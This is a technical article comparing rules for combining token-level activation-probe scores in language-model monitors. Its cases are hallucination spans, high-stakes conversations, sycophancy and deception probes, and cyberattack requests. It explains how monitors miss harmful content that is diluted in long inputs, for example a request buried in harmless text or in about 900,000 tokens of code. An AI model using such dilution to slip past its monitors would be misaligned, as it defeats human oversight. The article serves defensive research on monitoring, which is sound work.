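RAGTruth is a collection of responses in which human annotators marked the passages that contradict a supplied source document or have no support in it. Six language models wrote the responses, which answer questions, summarise documents or turn structured data into text. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) counted 13,277 marked spans in the 17,790 responses, with a median length of 5 tokens and a mean of 9.4.

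| Length of the marked span | Share of spans |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 10.5% |
| 2 to 5 tokens | 40.6% |
| 6 to 20 tokens | 39.8% |
| More than 20 tokens | 9.2% |

These "tokens" are whole words, because Itkin labels a word as an error when more than half of its characters lie inside a marked passage. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) reports a median span length of six to eight of the language models' own, shorter tokens, depending on the model. A typical RAGTruth error therefore falls between the 5-token and 10-token rows of the detection table, where the mean rule does very badly on long responses. Only about one span in eleven is longer than 20 words, but the mean rule needs a span of 37 tokens for a 50% chance of detecting it in a 1,000-token response.

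RAGTruth's responses average roughly 130 words (about 2.3 million words in total), so an average error span takes up about 7% of an average response. In a 5,000-word answer, the same span would take up 0.2%. The mean rule could therefore perform much better on RAGTruth than on a long report.

Erroneous words are strongly clustered. A word inside an error is followed by another word of the same error 90.2% of the time, while a correct word is followed by an erroneous one only 0.6% of the time. A window rule can use this clustering, unlike rules that ignore token order.

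### Two assumptions about the probe

The model assumes that the probe raises the score of every token in an error by the same amount. Snel and Oh's results suggest this could be wrong. They tested signals from the language model's output probabilities on RAGTruth responses by Llama 2 and Mistral models. Entropy (how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are) had an AUROC close to 0.8 at the first token of an error, but only slightly above 0.5 at later tokens in the same error.

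If a probe's scores behaved like this, only one token in the span would have a raised score, however many words the annotators had marked. A ten-token window would average that token with nine ordinary ones and reduce its separation by a factor of √10, so the max rule would be the better choice. Snel and Oh did not test activation probes, although they suggest that hidden states might strengthen the effect. A developer can check by plotting the probe's average score against position within the error span, and then match the window to the high-scoring stretch, which may be shorter than the error.

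The second assumption is the size of the raise, m = 2s, which corresponds to a token-level AUROC of 0.92. Itkin trained linear probes on four layers of the models that wrote the responses and reports much lower AUROCs, 0.54 for Llama-2-7B and 0.57 for Mistral-7B. In the Gaussian model, an AUROC of 0.57 corresponds to a raise of only 0.26s. A matched ten-token window would then have a separation of about 0.8, far below the threshold of 4.26. In a 1,000-token response, an error would have to run for about 260 tokens for a matched window to have an even chance of catching it.

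Itkin concludes that the models' internal states do not reliably show whether they are making an error. That could be too general, since the tests cover two 7-billion-parameter models and one type of error, and other probes may do better. But the example shows that no combining rule can compensate for a probe whose token scores carry very little information.

### Choosing the wrong window width

Error spans vary in length, so any single window width is wrong for most of them. Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, give a formula for the signal in a window that only partly matches the raised interval. If a window of w tokens contains v tokens of the span, its separation is

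vm / (s√w)

A window shorter than the span can lie entirely inside it, so v = w and the separation is m√w/s. A longer window can contain the whole span, but it also contains w − k ordinary tokens, and the separation is km/(s√w). In both cases, the separation is that of a window as long as the span, multiplied by the square root of the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. A window four times as long as the span, or a quarter as long, therefore gives half the separation of a matched window.

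The table gives the separation of the best-placed window for m = 2s.

| Window width | 5-token span | 10-token span | 20-token span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (max rule) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 (mean of a 1,000-token response) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

For a 1,000-token output, the threshold is about 4.26, and windows of 5 to about 22 tokens have at least a 50% chance of detecting a ten-token error. The 40-token window that McKenzie and colleagues chose by tuning would usually miss errors of five or ten tokens. It may suit their task, though, because their probe detects high-stakes conversations, where the relevant passage could be several sentences long. The 10-token windows of Kramár and colleagues and the 16-token windows of He and colleagues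 are closer to the length of RAGTruth's errors.

Separation understates how well windows shorter than the error span detect it, because more than one of them can fit inside the span. A ten-token span contains two separate five-token windows, and in a 1,000-token output the chance that at least one of them crosses the threshold is 83% or more. A 20-token window has the same separation, 4.5, but the lower bound on its chance of crossing is 58%.

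However, shorter windows protect less against isolated spikes, which matter more if the noise has heavier tails than a Gaussian. A harmless token with a score of 10s adds 2s to a five-token average, just above that window's threshold of 1.9s, but only 1s to a ten-token average, whose threshold is 1.35s. The max rule, whose threshold is 4.3s, would flag the response for this one token.

### Several widths at once

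A monitor that uses several window widths must either multiply each average by √w, where w is the window width, so that all widths have the same noise level, or set a separate threshold for each width. Keeping the highest average over all widths tends to favor the shortest windows, because their averages are the noisiest. If one of the widths is a single token, the highest average is always the highest token score, as in the max rule, because no average can exceed the largest score in its window.

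Suppose that a designer uses widths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens and allows each width a seventh of the 1% false-positive rate. The threshold at 1,000 tokens rises from 4.26 to 4.68 standard deviations of the window average. The eight-token window has a separation of 5.7 for a ten-token error, so the monitor detects the error at least 84% of the time. A single ten-token window would detect at least 98%, but only if the designer had guessed the right width. Any span between 1 and 64 tokens has a window in this set whose length is within a factor of √2 of its own, and that window keeps at least 84% of the matched separation. (The two 84% figures are a coincidence.)

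With cumulative sums of the scores, the average for any window takes one subtraction and one division, so using extra widths adds very little computation. A monitor that runs while the model is writing also has to store enough recent values for its widest window.

Chan and Walther study the extreme version, a scan of every interval of every length. They show that a single threshold for all the windows is inefficient even after the windows are standardised. A response of n tokens has n one-token windows but only ten non-overlapping windows that are each a tenth of the response. The one-token windows have many more chances to produce a high value by luck, so they determine the threshold for every width. The scan therefore needs a separation of about √(2 ln n) to detect a span of any length k, although about √(2 ln(n/k)) would be enough with a better method.

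They correct this by subtracting a larger penalty from the scores of shorter windows or by giving each group of similar widths its own threshold. Their simulations use 10,000 scores, a 5% false-positive rate and a raised interval whose matched window always has a separation of 4. The table shows the detection rates.

| Share of the sequence in the raised interval | One threshold | Penalty by width | Threshold by group of widths |
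|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 37% | 41% |
| 5% | 41% | 61% | 59% |
| 10% | 43% | 72% | 69% |
| 50% | 39% | 89% | 86% |

A short factual error in a long answer is closest to the first row, where one threshold on standardised windows works about as well as the alternatives. Width-dependent thresholds matter when the target can also fill a large part of the response, as a long harmful explanation might.

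### Top-k and quantile rules

I write the top-k rule's k as K here to avoid confusing it with the span length.

 

With a fixed K, the top-K rule behaves like a softened maximum. In error-free responses, the average of the ten highest scores is about 1.7s at 100 tokens, 2.7s at 1,000 and 3.4s at 10,000. The single highest score averages 2.5s, 3.2s and 3.9s at the same lengths. Both grow slowly with length, but the average of ten scores is less noisy. Under a normal approximation, the top-10 rule detects a ten-token error with m = 2s roughly 75%, 20% and 5% of the time at the three lengths. These rates are higher than the max rule's 36%, 12% and 4%, but far below the matched window's.

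A rule that averages a fixed fraction of the scores dilutes an error span once the span is shorter than that fraction of the output. With a fraction of 0.1, the rule averages 11 scores at 100 tokens, 101 at 1,000 and 1,001 at 10,000. A ten-token error can fill almost all of the first group but at most a tenth of the second and a hundredth of the third. Once dilution begins, the separation falls in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for the mean rule. The same approximation gives detection rates of roughly 75%, 15% and 3% at the three lengths.

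The quantile rule can be worse, because it limits how much a short error can contribute. At 1,000 tokens, the 95th percentile is the 51st-highest score, so the rule flags a response when at least 51 tokens score above the threshold. For a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold has to be at a level that about 36 ordinary tokens exceed on average. A ten-token error adds at most ten to that count, so even if the probe gave all ten tokens extremely high scores, the rule would flag only about one such response in five. The 99th percentile avoids this problem at 1,000 tokens but not at 10,000, where it is the 101st-highest score.

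Like the mean and max rules, the top-k and quantile rules ignore the order of the tokens. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analyse how well any such order-blind rule can do. In their model, a small number of n independent Gaussian scores have a raised mean, at unknown and scattered positions, and the raise is smaller than s√(2 ln n). Their results hold in the limit of large n:

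- When there are fewer than about √n raised scores, a method that adds up evidence from all n scores can't detect them. At 1,000 tokens, √n is 32.
- When there are fewer than about n^(1/4) raised scores, the maximum does as well as any order-blind rule. At 1,000 tokens, n^(1/4) is about 6, and at 10,000 tokens it is 10.
- Between these two numbers, other order-blind rules can detect raises that the maximum misses.

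In the range where the maximum falls short, the best evidence can be an unusually large number of fairly high scores. Donoho and Jin's method, higher criticism, counts the scores above each of many levels, compares each count with the number expected from noise and keeps the largest standardised excess. The name comes from John Tukey, who told of a researcher pleased to find 11 significant results in 250 tests at the 5% level, when chance would produce 12.5. A quantile rule makes a similar comparison at a single level, which the designer has to choose in advance. Higher criticism reaches the theoretical limit for rules that ignore token order, and it does not require an estimate of how many scores are raised or by how much.

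The typical RAGTruth span is 5 to 10 tokens long, which is close to n^(1/4) for responses of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. The theory therefore suggests that rules that ignore token order can improve little on the maximum for such errors. Walther finds that the smallest detectable raise is lower by a factor of about √k when the raised scores are consecutive rather than scattered. He also warns that results of this kind become accurate very slowly as n grows. In his simulations of scattered scores, they were still a poor guide at sample sizes of a million, so he recommends simulation instead. For monitors, the factor of about 2 at 1,000 tokens in the worked example is probably a better guide than √k.

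### The moving average's equivalent width

The exponential moving average (EMA) behaves like a window whose width depends on α. For independent scores, the sum of its squared weights determines how much noise is left. The weights are α, α(1 − α), α(1 − α)² and so on, and their squares add up to α/(2 − α). A plain average of w scores has a sum of squared weights of 1/w. The EMA therefore removes as much noise as a window of width

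w = (2 − α) / α

*Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) gives the same expression for the EMA's effective sample size, and notes that this size depends mainly on the smoothing parameter, not on how many values the average has processed. *The Science and Practice of Trend-Following Systems* (2026), on trading strategies, likewise matches an EMA to a moving average with the same variance.

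Cunningham et al. and Kramár et al. use α = 0.5, which gives an equivalent width of 3 tokens. At α = 0.1, the width is 19 tokens. Matching the noise of a ten-token window requires α = 2/(10 + 1), or about 0.18.

The equivalence covers the noise only, because an EMA takes time to respond to an error. After k raised tokens, it has risen by m(1 − (1 − α)^k), so its separation at the end of the span is

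(m/s) · (1 − (1 − α)^k) · √((2 − α)/α)

For a ten-token error with m = 2s, an EMA with α = 0.5 gives a separation of 3.5, the same as a three-token window and well below the threshold of about 4.26 at 1,000 tokens. The best setting, α ≈ 0.12, gives 5.7, or 90% of the matched window's 6.3. In this model, a well-chosen EMA therefore does nearly as well as a matched window, but α = 0.5 averages over too few tokens for an error this long.

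## Comparisons of the rules on texts of ordinary length

The dilution calculations were for an error that occupies only a few tokens, but some properties raise the score of nearly every token. The span length k is then close to n, and the mean rule's separation, km/(s√n), is about m√n/s, which grows with length. Raising each of 200 token scores by 0.2s gives the mean rule a separation of 2.8. The highest score also rises by 0.2s, but the highest of 200 independent Gaussian scores has a standard deviation of about 0.4s, so the max rule's separation is about 0.5. The mean rule should therefore do well on properties that affect most tokens, and rules that can pick out a few tokens should do well on local ones. Several studies have compared the rules on texts of up to about 800 tokens, and their results mostly fit this prediction.

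### Six rules on high-stakes conversations

The widest comparison is by McKenzie and colleagues, whose probes detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as a request for medical advice. They trained a separate probe for each of six rules on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 texts generated by GPT-4o and averaging about 99 tokens. They tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, using GPT-4o to label the texts and keeping equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples.

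| Dataset | Content | Average length in tokens | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts that try to elicit harmful replies | 23 | 1,513 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 170 | 540 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with an assistant | 276 | 2,984 |
| MTS Dialog | Doctor–patient conversations | 328 | 86 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 785 | 604 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations that involve software tools | 804 | 734 |

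The attention, softmax and mean rules did best, and differed little from one another. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, while softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. The last-token rule did poorly throughout. The max rule and the max of rolling means nearly matched the top three on MTS Dialog but not elsewhere. The leading probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.92 across the six datasets, with 0.95 on Anthropic HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming. They scored above 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts.

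McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, and that only the three leading rules take all of them into account. The max rule depends only on the highest-scoring token, which may suit MTS Dialog if specific words determine the stakes there. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the activation at the last token also depends on all the earlier tokens and could in principle summarise the conversation. The poor last-token results suggest that, at this layer, it does not summarise the stakes well.

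The near-tie on MTS Dialog is also weak evidence, because that test set has only 86 texts. With so few texts, an AUROC of 0.9 has a 95% interval of about ±0.07. The differences between the rules are somewhat more reliable than that, because the rules were compared on the same texts. However, the published error bars include only the variation across three training runs with different random seeds and leave out the variation from the choice of test texts.

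Some features of the design probably favoured rules that use every token. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each whole text from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded texts with ratings of 4 to 7. A mostly harmless conversation with one alarming sentence could easily receive a middling rating and be excluded from the test. The researchers also removed training texts in which a few words gave away the label. This stops a probe from relying on vocabulary, but it also removes examples that a probe could classify from a single token.

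The max of rolling means used a 40-token window, which was poorly suited to the shortest texts. Most Aya prompts are shorter than 40 tokens, so they have no full window. If the software averages the whole prompt instead, the rule is the same as the mean. About 37% of the synthetic training texts were about 20 words long, so many of them were probably also shorter than the window.

The choice of rule also affects training. Under the max rule, a text's score depends on one token, so the probe learns from only one activation per text, whereas under the mean rule it learns from all of them. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean probe performed best when training data was scarce, and that the attention and softmax probes needed a minimum amount of data to reach their best results. EleutherAI found that mean probes were more accurate when trained with the optimisation algorithm LBFGS than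 with AdamW, which McKenzie and colleagues used for all their probes. The small gap between the attention and mean probes could therefore partly reflect training rather than the rules themselves.

Bajwa and Poesio ran a similar test on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, using the same synthetic training data and the Anthropic HH-RLHF test set. The logistic-regression probe with the mean rule had the highest AUROC, 0.774, followed by attention pooling at 0.755 and the difference-of-means probe with the mean rule at 0.737. The two last-token probes scored 0.687 and 0.686. Using every token was therefore better on this model too, although all five scores are far below the 0.95 that McKenzie and colleagues report. Bajwa and Poesio suggest model size as the reason, but they also note that McKenzie and colleagues' own probe fell only from 0.916 to 0.887, averaged over datasets, between a 70-billion-parameter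 model and an 8-billion-parameter one. Other differences, such as the smaller training set and the choice of layer, probably contributed.

### Signals at the end of a reply

Bajwa and Poesio's results for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) reverse the order. In their data, a user claims to be a professor, states a false belief and asks for the assistant's view, and the assistant either repeats the belief or corrects it. On held-out examples of the same kind, the two last-token probes reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.975, and attention pooling reached 0.974. The same three probes led on arithmetic questions, a subject not in the training data, where the best last-token probe scored 0.879. The mean-rule probes came last on both sets.

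The replies follow a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in", so a sycophantic reply and an honest one usually differ only in the final content word. In Bajwa and Poesio's example pair, the probe scores 12 tokens of one reply and 14 of the other. If one token in 13 carries the signal and the rest add independent noise, averaging keeps 1/√13, or 28%, of that token's separation, so dilution can matter even in a single sentence. Attention pooling avoids most of the loss because it learns which tokens to weight. In one example, it gave 38% of its weight to the token that echoed the user's answer, about five times an equal share of 13 tokens.

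This dilution depends on the data as much as on the behaviour. Real sycophancy may also appear in a reply's tone, its omissions or a paragraph of false reasoning, in which case the mean would include more signal. Bajwa and Poesio did not check whether their probes can distinguish sycophantic agreement from agreement with a true belief, so the AUROCs may partly measure whether the reply repeats the user's answer.

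Their third behaviour, deception, shows that the choice of rule can matter less than the method for finding the probe's direction. On the two outside test sets combined, the best mean-rule probe had an AUROC of 0.722 and the best last-token probe 0.696, a gap of only 0.026. That last-token probe used difference of means, and one that used logistic regression scored 0.571, or 0.125 lower. The deception training examples had a median of only six scored tokens, so the rules had little room to differ.

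EleutherAI found a similar reversal between two collections of classification datasets, using activations from two small Gemma models and measuring accuracy instead of AUROC. Mean probes generally beat last-token probes on the first collection, which includes news topics, banking questions and product reviews. Last-token probes generally won on the second, which comes from an earlier study of individual neurons. Attention probes mostly matched the better of the two simple rules on each dataset. With eight heads, they mostly beat mean probes on the first collection but did not clearly beat last-token probes on the second, even though the last-token rule is a special case of the attention probe. A learned rule can therefore adapt to whether the signal is spread out or local, but training does not always find the best weights.

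### A direction from the last token, used on every token

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares the rules on one local and one spread property in three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The local property is whether an answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, is true. The spread property is whether a Yelp review is positive. The researchers pooled only the answer's tokens for TruthfulQA and only the first 120 words of each review for Yelp.

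The last-token rule and the max rule used the same probe direction, calculated from the activations at the last token of each training text. Mean pooling used a separate direction, calculated from each text's averaged activations. The table gives the AUROC of the last-token rule and the change under the other two, with 95% intervals.

| Property | Model | Last token | Max | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
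| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 (−0.066 to −0.036) | −0.016 (−0.026 to −0.007) |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 (−0.114 to −0.073) | −0.007 (−0.015 to +0.001) |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 (−0.126 to −0.078) | −0.013 (−0.023 to −0.005) |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 (−0.063 to −0.025) | +0.006 (−0.001 to +0.015) |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 (−0.106 to −0.050) | +0.015 (+0.003 to +0.029) |
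| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 (−0.076 to −0.034) | +0.009 (+0.001 to +0.019) |

The max rule was significantly worse than the last token in all six cases. For truthfulness on Gemma, it raised the share of pairs in which a false answer outranks a true one from 3.1% to 13.2%. Mean pooling was slightly better than the last token for sentiment on every model, but no gain remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. For truthfulness, mean pooling was worse on every model, significantly so on Llama and Gemma. The researchers suggest that averaging doesn't hurt sentiment detection because sentiment runs through the whole review.

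The researchers acknowledge an important limit of the same study: they never calculated a direction from the activations at all token positions. Tokens in the middle of a text have a different average activation and spread, so a direction that works at the end may work badly there. In the researchers' view, the max rule's losses show that a last-token direction does not transfer to every token, not that a direction fitted to individual tokens would do worse.

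The Gaussian model supports their interpretation. An AUROC of 0.957 at the last token corresponds to a raise of 2.4s. If an answer had ten other tokens whose probe scores were pure noise, the max rule's AUROC would fall to about 0.84, because a noisy token would often outscore the informative one. The max rule's measured AUROCs for truthfulness, 0.87 to 0.91, are not much higher. If those ten tokens held no information about truth, averaging all eleven would reduce the AUROC to about 0.70, but mean pooling scored between 0.94 and 0.96. The earlier tokens therefore probably carry information about truth, which a direction calculated from the averages can use and the last-token direction largely misses.

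This mismatch is unlikely to explain all of the max rule's weakness. The researchers also tried the max rule with a direction calculated from averaged activations, and it never did better than the last token. McKenzie and colleagues trained their max probe with the max rule from the start, and it still did worse on most of their datasets. For a property that is spread over a text, the max rule seems to discard useful evidence even when the probe is trained with it. Neither study is a fair test of the max rule for a local property, because McKenzie and colleagues labelled whole conversations and the other study trained no probe for the max rule.

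### A running mean on arithmetic chains

A monitor can also keep a cumulative mean, which it updates at each token and which weights all the scores so far equally. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) studied this rule in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, using arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They planted a wrong answer in an earlier step of some conversations and trained linear probes to detect it. They used four models and tested one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

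Goel and colleagues compared the last token with the mean of all tokens at each model's best layer. The two AUROCs never differed by more than 0.005, and neither method was consistently ahead. All the values were at least 0.98, which leaves little room for a difference.

At layer 0, which contains only the token embeddings, the mean gave an AUROC of about 0.91 on Qwen2.5-3B, while the last token was at chance. Goel and colleagues attribute this to information from tokens that follow the planted error. However, an embedding depends on the token's identity and not on its context, so a mean of embeddings acts much like a count of the words and digits in the prompt. The high AUROC more likely reflects surface differences between correct and corrupted conversations, and the last token is at chance because it gives no such information. Averaging can therefore give a probe access to superficial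 cues as well as to useful evidence.

In token-by-token plots of the cumulative mean for three clean and three corrupted conversations from a Qwen model, the corrupted ones crossed the threshold when the wrong number entered the average and stayed above it. The clean ones sometimes crossed it briefly near the start, then settled below. Six conversations can only illustrate the pattern, but early crossings are expected because the average then covers only a few tokens. A monitor that flags the first crossing would raise false alarms on the clean conversations that crossed early, while a monitor that uses only the final average would not.

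The corrupted averages may stay high because every later token is processed with the wrong number in its context. If only an error's first token stood out, as in Snel and Oh's results, a cumulative mean would fall back towards its normal level as the text continued. Replies in these arithmetic tests are also short. Qwen3-4B without extended reasoning generated 18 tokens on average, too few to dilute high scores much.

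Goel and colleagues also compared the maximum probe score across the steps of a problem with persistence, the share of steps that scored above the threshold. Before the experiment, they predicted that persistence would better identify which planted errors lead to a wrong final answer. Neither measure identified these errors in any model. The probe's scores were almost always high when a planted error was present, whether or not the final answer was wrong, so there was little useful variation in the scores for any rule to use.

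### Length and thresholds

None of these studies lengthens a text while keeping everything else the same. The average text length in McKenzie and colleagues' datasets ranges from 23 to 804 tokens, but the datasets also differ in subject, source and number of speakers. If a rule does better on medical reports than on short prompts, the cause could be length or any of these other differences.

The researchers calculated AUROC separately for each dataset, so it would also fail to show a shift in scores between datasets. If token scores are independent, a max-rule threshold that flags 1% of harmless 23-token prompts would flag about 30% of harmless 804-token conversations, even if AUROC were excellent on both datasets.

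McKenzie and colleagues' results suggest that scores do shift between datasets, although for reasons other than length alone. The share of texts with a given score that were really high-stakes varied between datasets, and Mental Health and MTS Dialog were among the worst calibrated. For this reason, they used each dataset's median score instead of a fixed 0.5 to choose which uncertain cases to send to a larger model. Their best probe also detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, despite its high AUROC.

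Even with the attention rule, their hand-written test prompts produced a false alarm and a weakened signal on very short texts. A question about leaving through emergency exit doors with a food delivery received a high-stakes score, which became low-stakes when the researchers removed the word "emergency". They also found that placing a harmful request inside a harmless one can lower the score. Their example asks for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona, followed by instructions for harassing people in the street, and the harmful part makes up more than half of the words.

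## Tests on inputs far longer than the training texts

The harmful part of an input can be much smaller than in the Barcelona prompt. A 100-token harmful request pasted into a million tokens of source code makes up 0.01% of the input. Training a probe on such long inputs takes a lot of compute, so developers would prefer to train on short texts and choose a combining rule that still works on long ones. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both tried this, and the Google DeepMind study measured false alarms and misses separately on inputs of about 900,000 tokens.

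### One probe and two scoring rules

The EMA rule for probes comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who wanted a low-compute way to detect prompts that seek help with biological weapons. In 2025 they trained a linear probe under the mean rule on about 70,000 prompts that Claude 3.5 models had generated, half of them harmful. At test time they scored the same probe with the mean and with the highest value of an EMA with α = 0.5, so any difference between the two results comes from the combining rule.

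The probe was compared with ordinary text classifiers trained from smaller models in the Claude 3 Sonnet family. These classifiers, labelled XS, S, M and L, need about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the monitored model's compute. On log-space AUROC, the probe with the mean rule did worse than even the XS classifier. With the EMA rule, the same probe scored between the S and M classifiers, using an illustrative 0.1% of the monitored model's compute.

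Cunningham and colleagues attribute the mean rule's weakness to dilution in long prompts. Their result fits this explanation, but they report one score for the whole test set. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap between the mean and the exponential moving average (EMA) comes from long prompts, or whether the EMA raised more false alarms on long harmless prompts.

Individual token scores vary much more than averages do, and a probe with large weights can do well at separating the averages it was trained on while giving some tokens extreme scores. To limit this, the researchers penalized large weights 100 times as strongly as they did for their last-token probe.

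The last-token probe is another way to avoid dilution. The researchers appended a question to each prompt, asking whether the dialogue contained harmful biological information, and scored only the question's final token. This relies on the model's attention to gather evidence from the rest of the prompt. The probe did about as well as the EMA probe, but processing the extra text uses about 3% of the model's compute.

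### Attack requests inside a million tokens of code

Kramár and colleagues ran the most demanding test of the combining rules. They trained probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The training set had 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks (each under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns.

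The researchers made long harmless inputs by adding related GitHub repositories before or after coding requests from their short test set. These inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens. The researchers made long attacks similarly, placing a short harmful request at the start of the code, at the end, or just before the last repository.

They chose each probe's threshold using only short validation prompts, weighting the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate. They trained every design from 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. The long inputs therefore tested both the probe's weights and its threshold at lengths that neither had been fitted to.

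The table gives the false-positive and miss rates on short and long inputs. "Attention" is attention pooling over the whole text. MultiMax and rolling-window attention are explained below.

| Design | FPR, short | FPR, long | Miss rate, short | Miss rate, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean rule | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear, EMA then maximum | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
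| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in testing | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-window attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Rolling-window attention in training, MultiMax in testing | 0.5% | 1.85% | 8.12% | 1.73% |
| Attention trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |

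Under the mean rule, the probe flagged 0.9% of the long attacks and 0.5% of the long harmless inputs, so its score carried almost no information about whether a long input contained an attack. The EMA probe, which uses the same linear formula and was also trained with the mean, caught over 98% of the long attacks but also flagged more than one in eight of the long harmless inputs.

False-positive rates on short and long inputs can reasonably be compared because the long harmless inputs contain coding requests from the short test set, but miss rates are less comparable because the long attacks use different harmful requests. Several designs had lower miss rates on long attacks than on short ones. This may be partly because the harmful requests in the long attacks were easier to detect, or because the monitors flagged something in the harmless code. The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long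 attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless inputs, so its 0.0% miss rate is weak evidence that it can detect attacks.

These rates come from modest numbers of inputs. For every probe except the one trained on long inputs, the long false-positive rates are multiples of 1/812, which matches the 812 harmless inputs listed in the appendix, and the miss rates are multiples of 1/231, so they probably come from only 231 attacks. The appendix, however, lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set, of which 436 remained after the researchers removed requests that overlapped with the training data. On 231 attacks, the miss rates of 3.03% and 1.73% correspond to seven misses and four, and the 95% interval for seven misses runs from about 1% to 6%. The two long-input rates for the probe trained on long inputs are not multiples of either fraction, so its test set was probably different.

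### How fast false alarms grew

If the short harmless prompts also had fewer than 10,000 tokens, each long input was at least 90 times as long as a short prompt. If 10,000-token stretches were independent, the any-alarm formula predicts that the EMA probe's false-positive rate would rise from 1.01% on short prompts to at least 60% on long inputs. The measured rate was 13.55%, about what 14 independent short prompts would produce. For rolling-window attention, the formula predicts at least 47%, but the measured rate was 1.23%, equivalent to fewer than two short prompts.

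These false alarms therefore grew much more slowly than they would with independent stretches, probably because the added text was all ordinary open-source code, most of which may contain nothing that could push a token above the threshold. If the crossings came mainly from the few repositories that resemble attack code, the FPR would level off, as in the earlier example with 10% of subjects. The 20-head MultiMax probe is the exception, since its 82% FPR exceeds the 64% that 90 independent stretches would give.

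The study tests only short prompts and inputs close to the model's length limit, so it can't show how the growth proceeds at lengths in between. It also doesn't test other kinds of long harmless input, such as collections of security reports or penetration-testing manuals, which would contain many more passages that resemble an attack request.

The multi-turn test includes harmless conversations about cybersecurity that imitate the gradual escalation of a real attack. The EMA probe flagged 75.41% of them, compared with 8.20% for the same type of linear probe under the mean rule and 11.48% for rolling-window attention. The EMA probe's false alarms thus come from subject matter as well as length.

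Two details of the setup may have hurt the EMA's results. Kramár and colleagues ran the EMA over logits, and a single extreme token can raise a logit much further than a probability. They also tuned their training procedure for probes with many more parameters than a linear probe. In a separate test on an open model, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for a logistic regression from earlier work. A better-trained linear probe might raise fewer false alarms, but it is unlikely to fix the mean rule, because a few hundred tokens barely change an average over 900,000.

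### Why attention pooling missed the planted requests

The attention probe did well on short attacks but missed 88% of the long ones. It divides each token's weight by a sum that grows with input length, so any fixed passage gets a smaller share of the weight.

If a harmful request has 50 tokens, and u·hₜ is 6 higher for each of them than for ordinary tokens, each request token has e⁶ ≈ 403 times the softmax weight of an ordinary one. The request then gets 96% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 2% in a 900,000-token prompt. If the request tokens score 4 and the ordinary tokens −4, the combined score falls from 3.6 in the shorter prompt to −3.8 in the longer one.

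The request would need an advantage of 9.8 instead of 6 to keep half the weight at 900,000 tokens, but only 2.9 at 1,000 tokens. Training a probe only on short texts doesn't push it to learn the larger advantage, because the smaller one already gives a good score.

In Kramár and colleagues' results, softmax weighting raised no false alarms on 812 long harmless inputs but missed most of the long attacks. The same pattern appears with the stricter thresholds described below. These results contradict their statement, made when introducing MultiMax, that softmax weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", which would mean too many false alarms. Their next explanation, that a hard maximum prevents dilution when harmful content is a small part of a long text, fits the measurements better.

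Language models that classify text directly also miss more harmful requests in long inputs. In the Gemini study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55.41% of the long attacks, although the larger Flash and Pro models missed 6.06% and 13.42%. *LongGuard* (2026) measures the effect in safety classifiers that read text rather than activations. As inputs grow from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe texts these classifiers catch falls by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of safe texts they correctly pass falls by only 1.3 points.

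*LongGuard* also separates the effect of dilution from that of length. The detection rate falls from 76% to 25% when harmless text fills the extra space, but by only about 18 points when the added text repeats the unsafe content. Most of the loss therefore comes from the shrinking share of unsafe content. Dilution is built into the formulas for the mean and attention rules, but it can also affect a classifier with no such formula.

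### MultiMax, step by step

Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax to remove the sum over the whole text. It works as follows:

1. A small neural network, with two layers of width 100, converts each token's activation into a shorter vector yₜ.
2. Each of the probe's heads (10 by default) has its own learned vector v. Multiplying v by yₜ gives that head's score for the token.
3. For each head, the probe keeps the highest score in the text.
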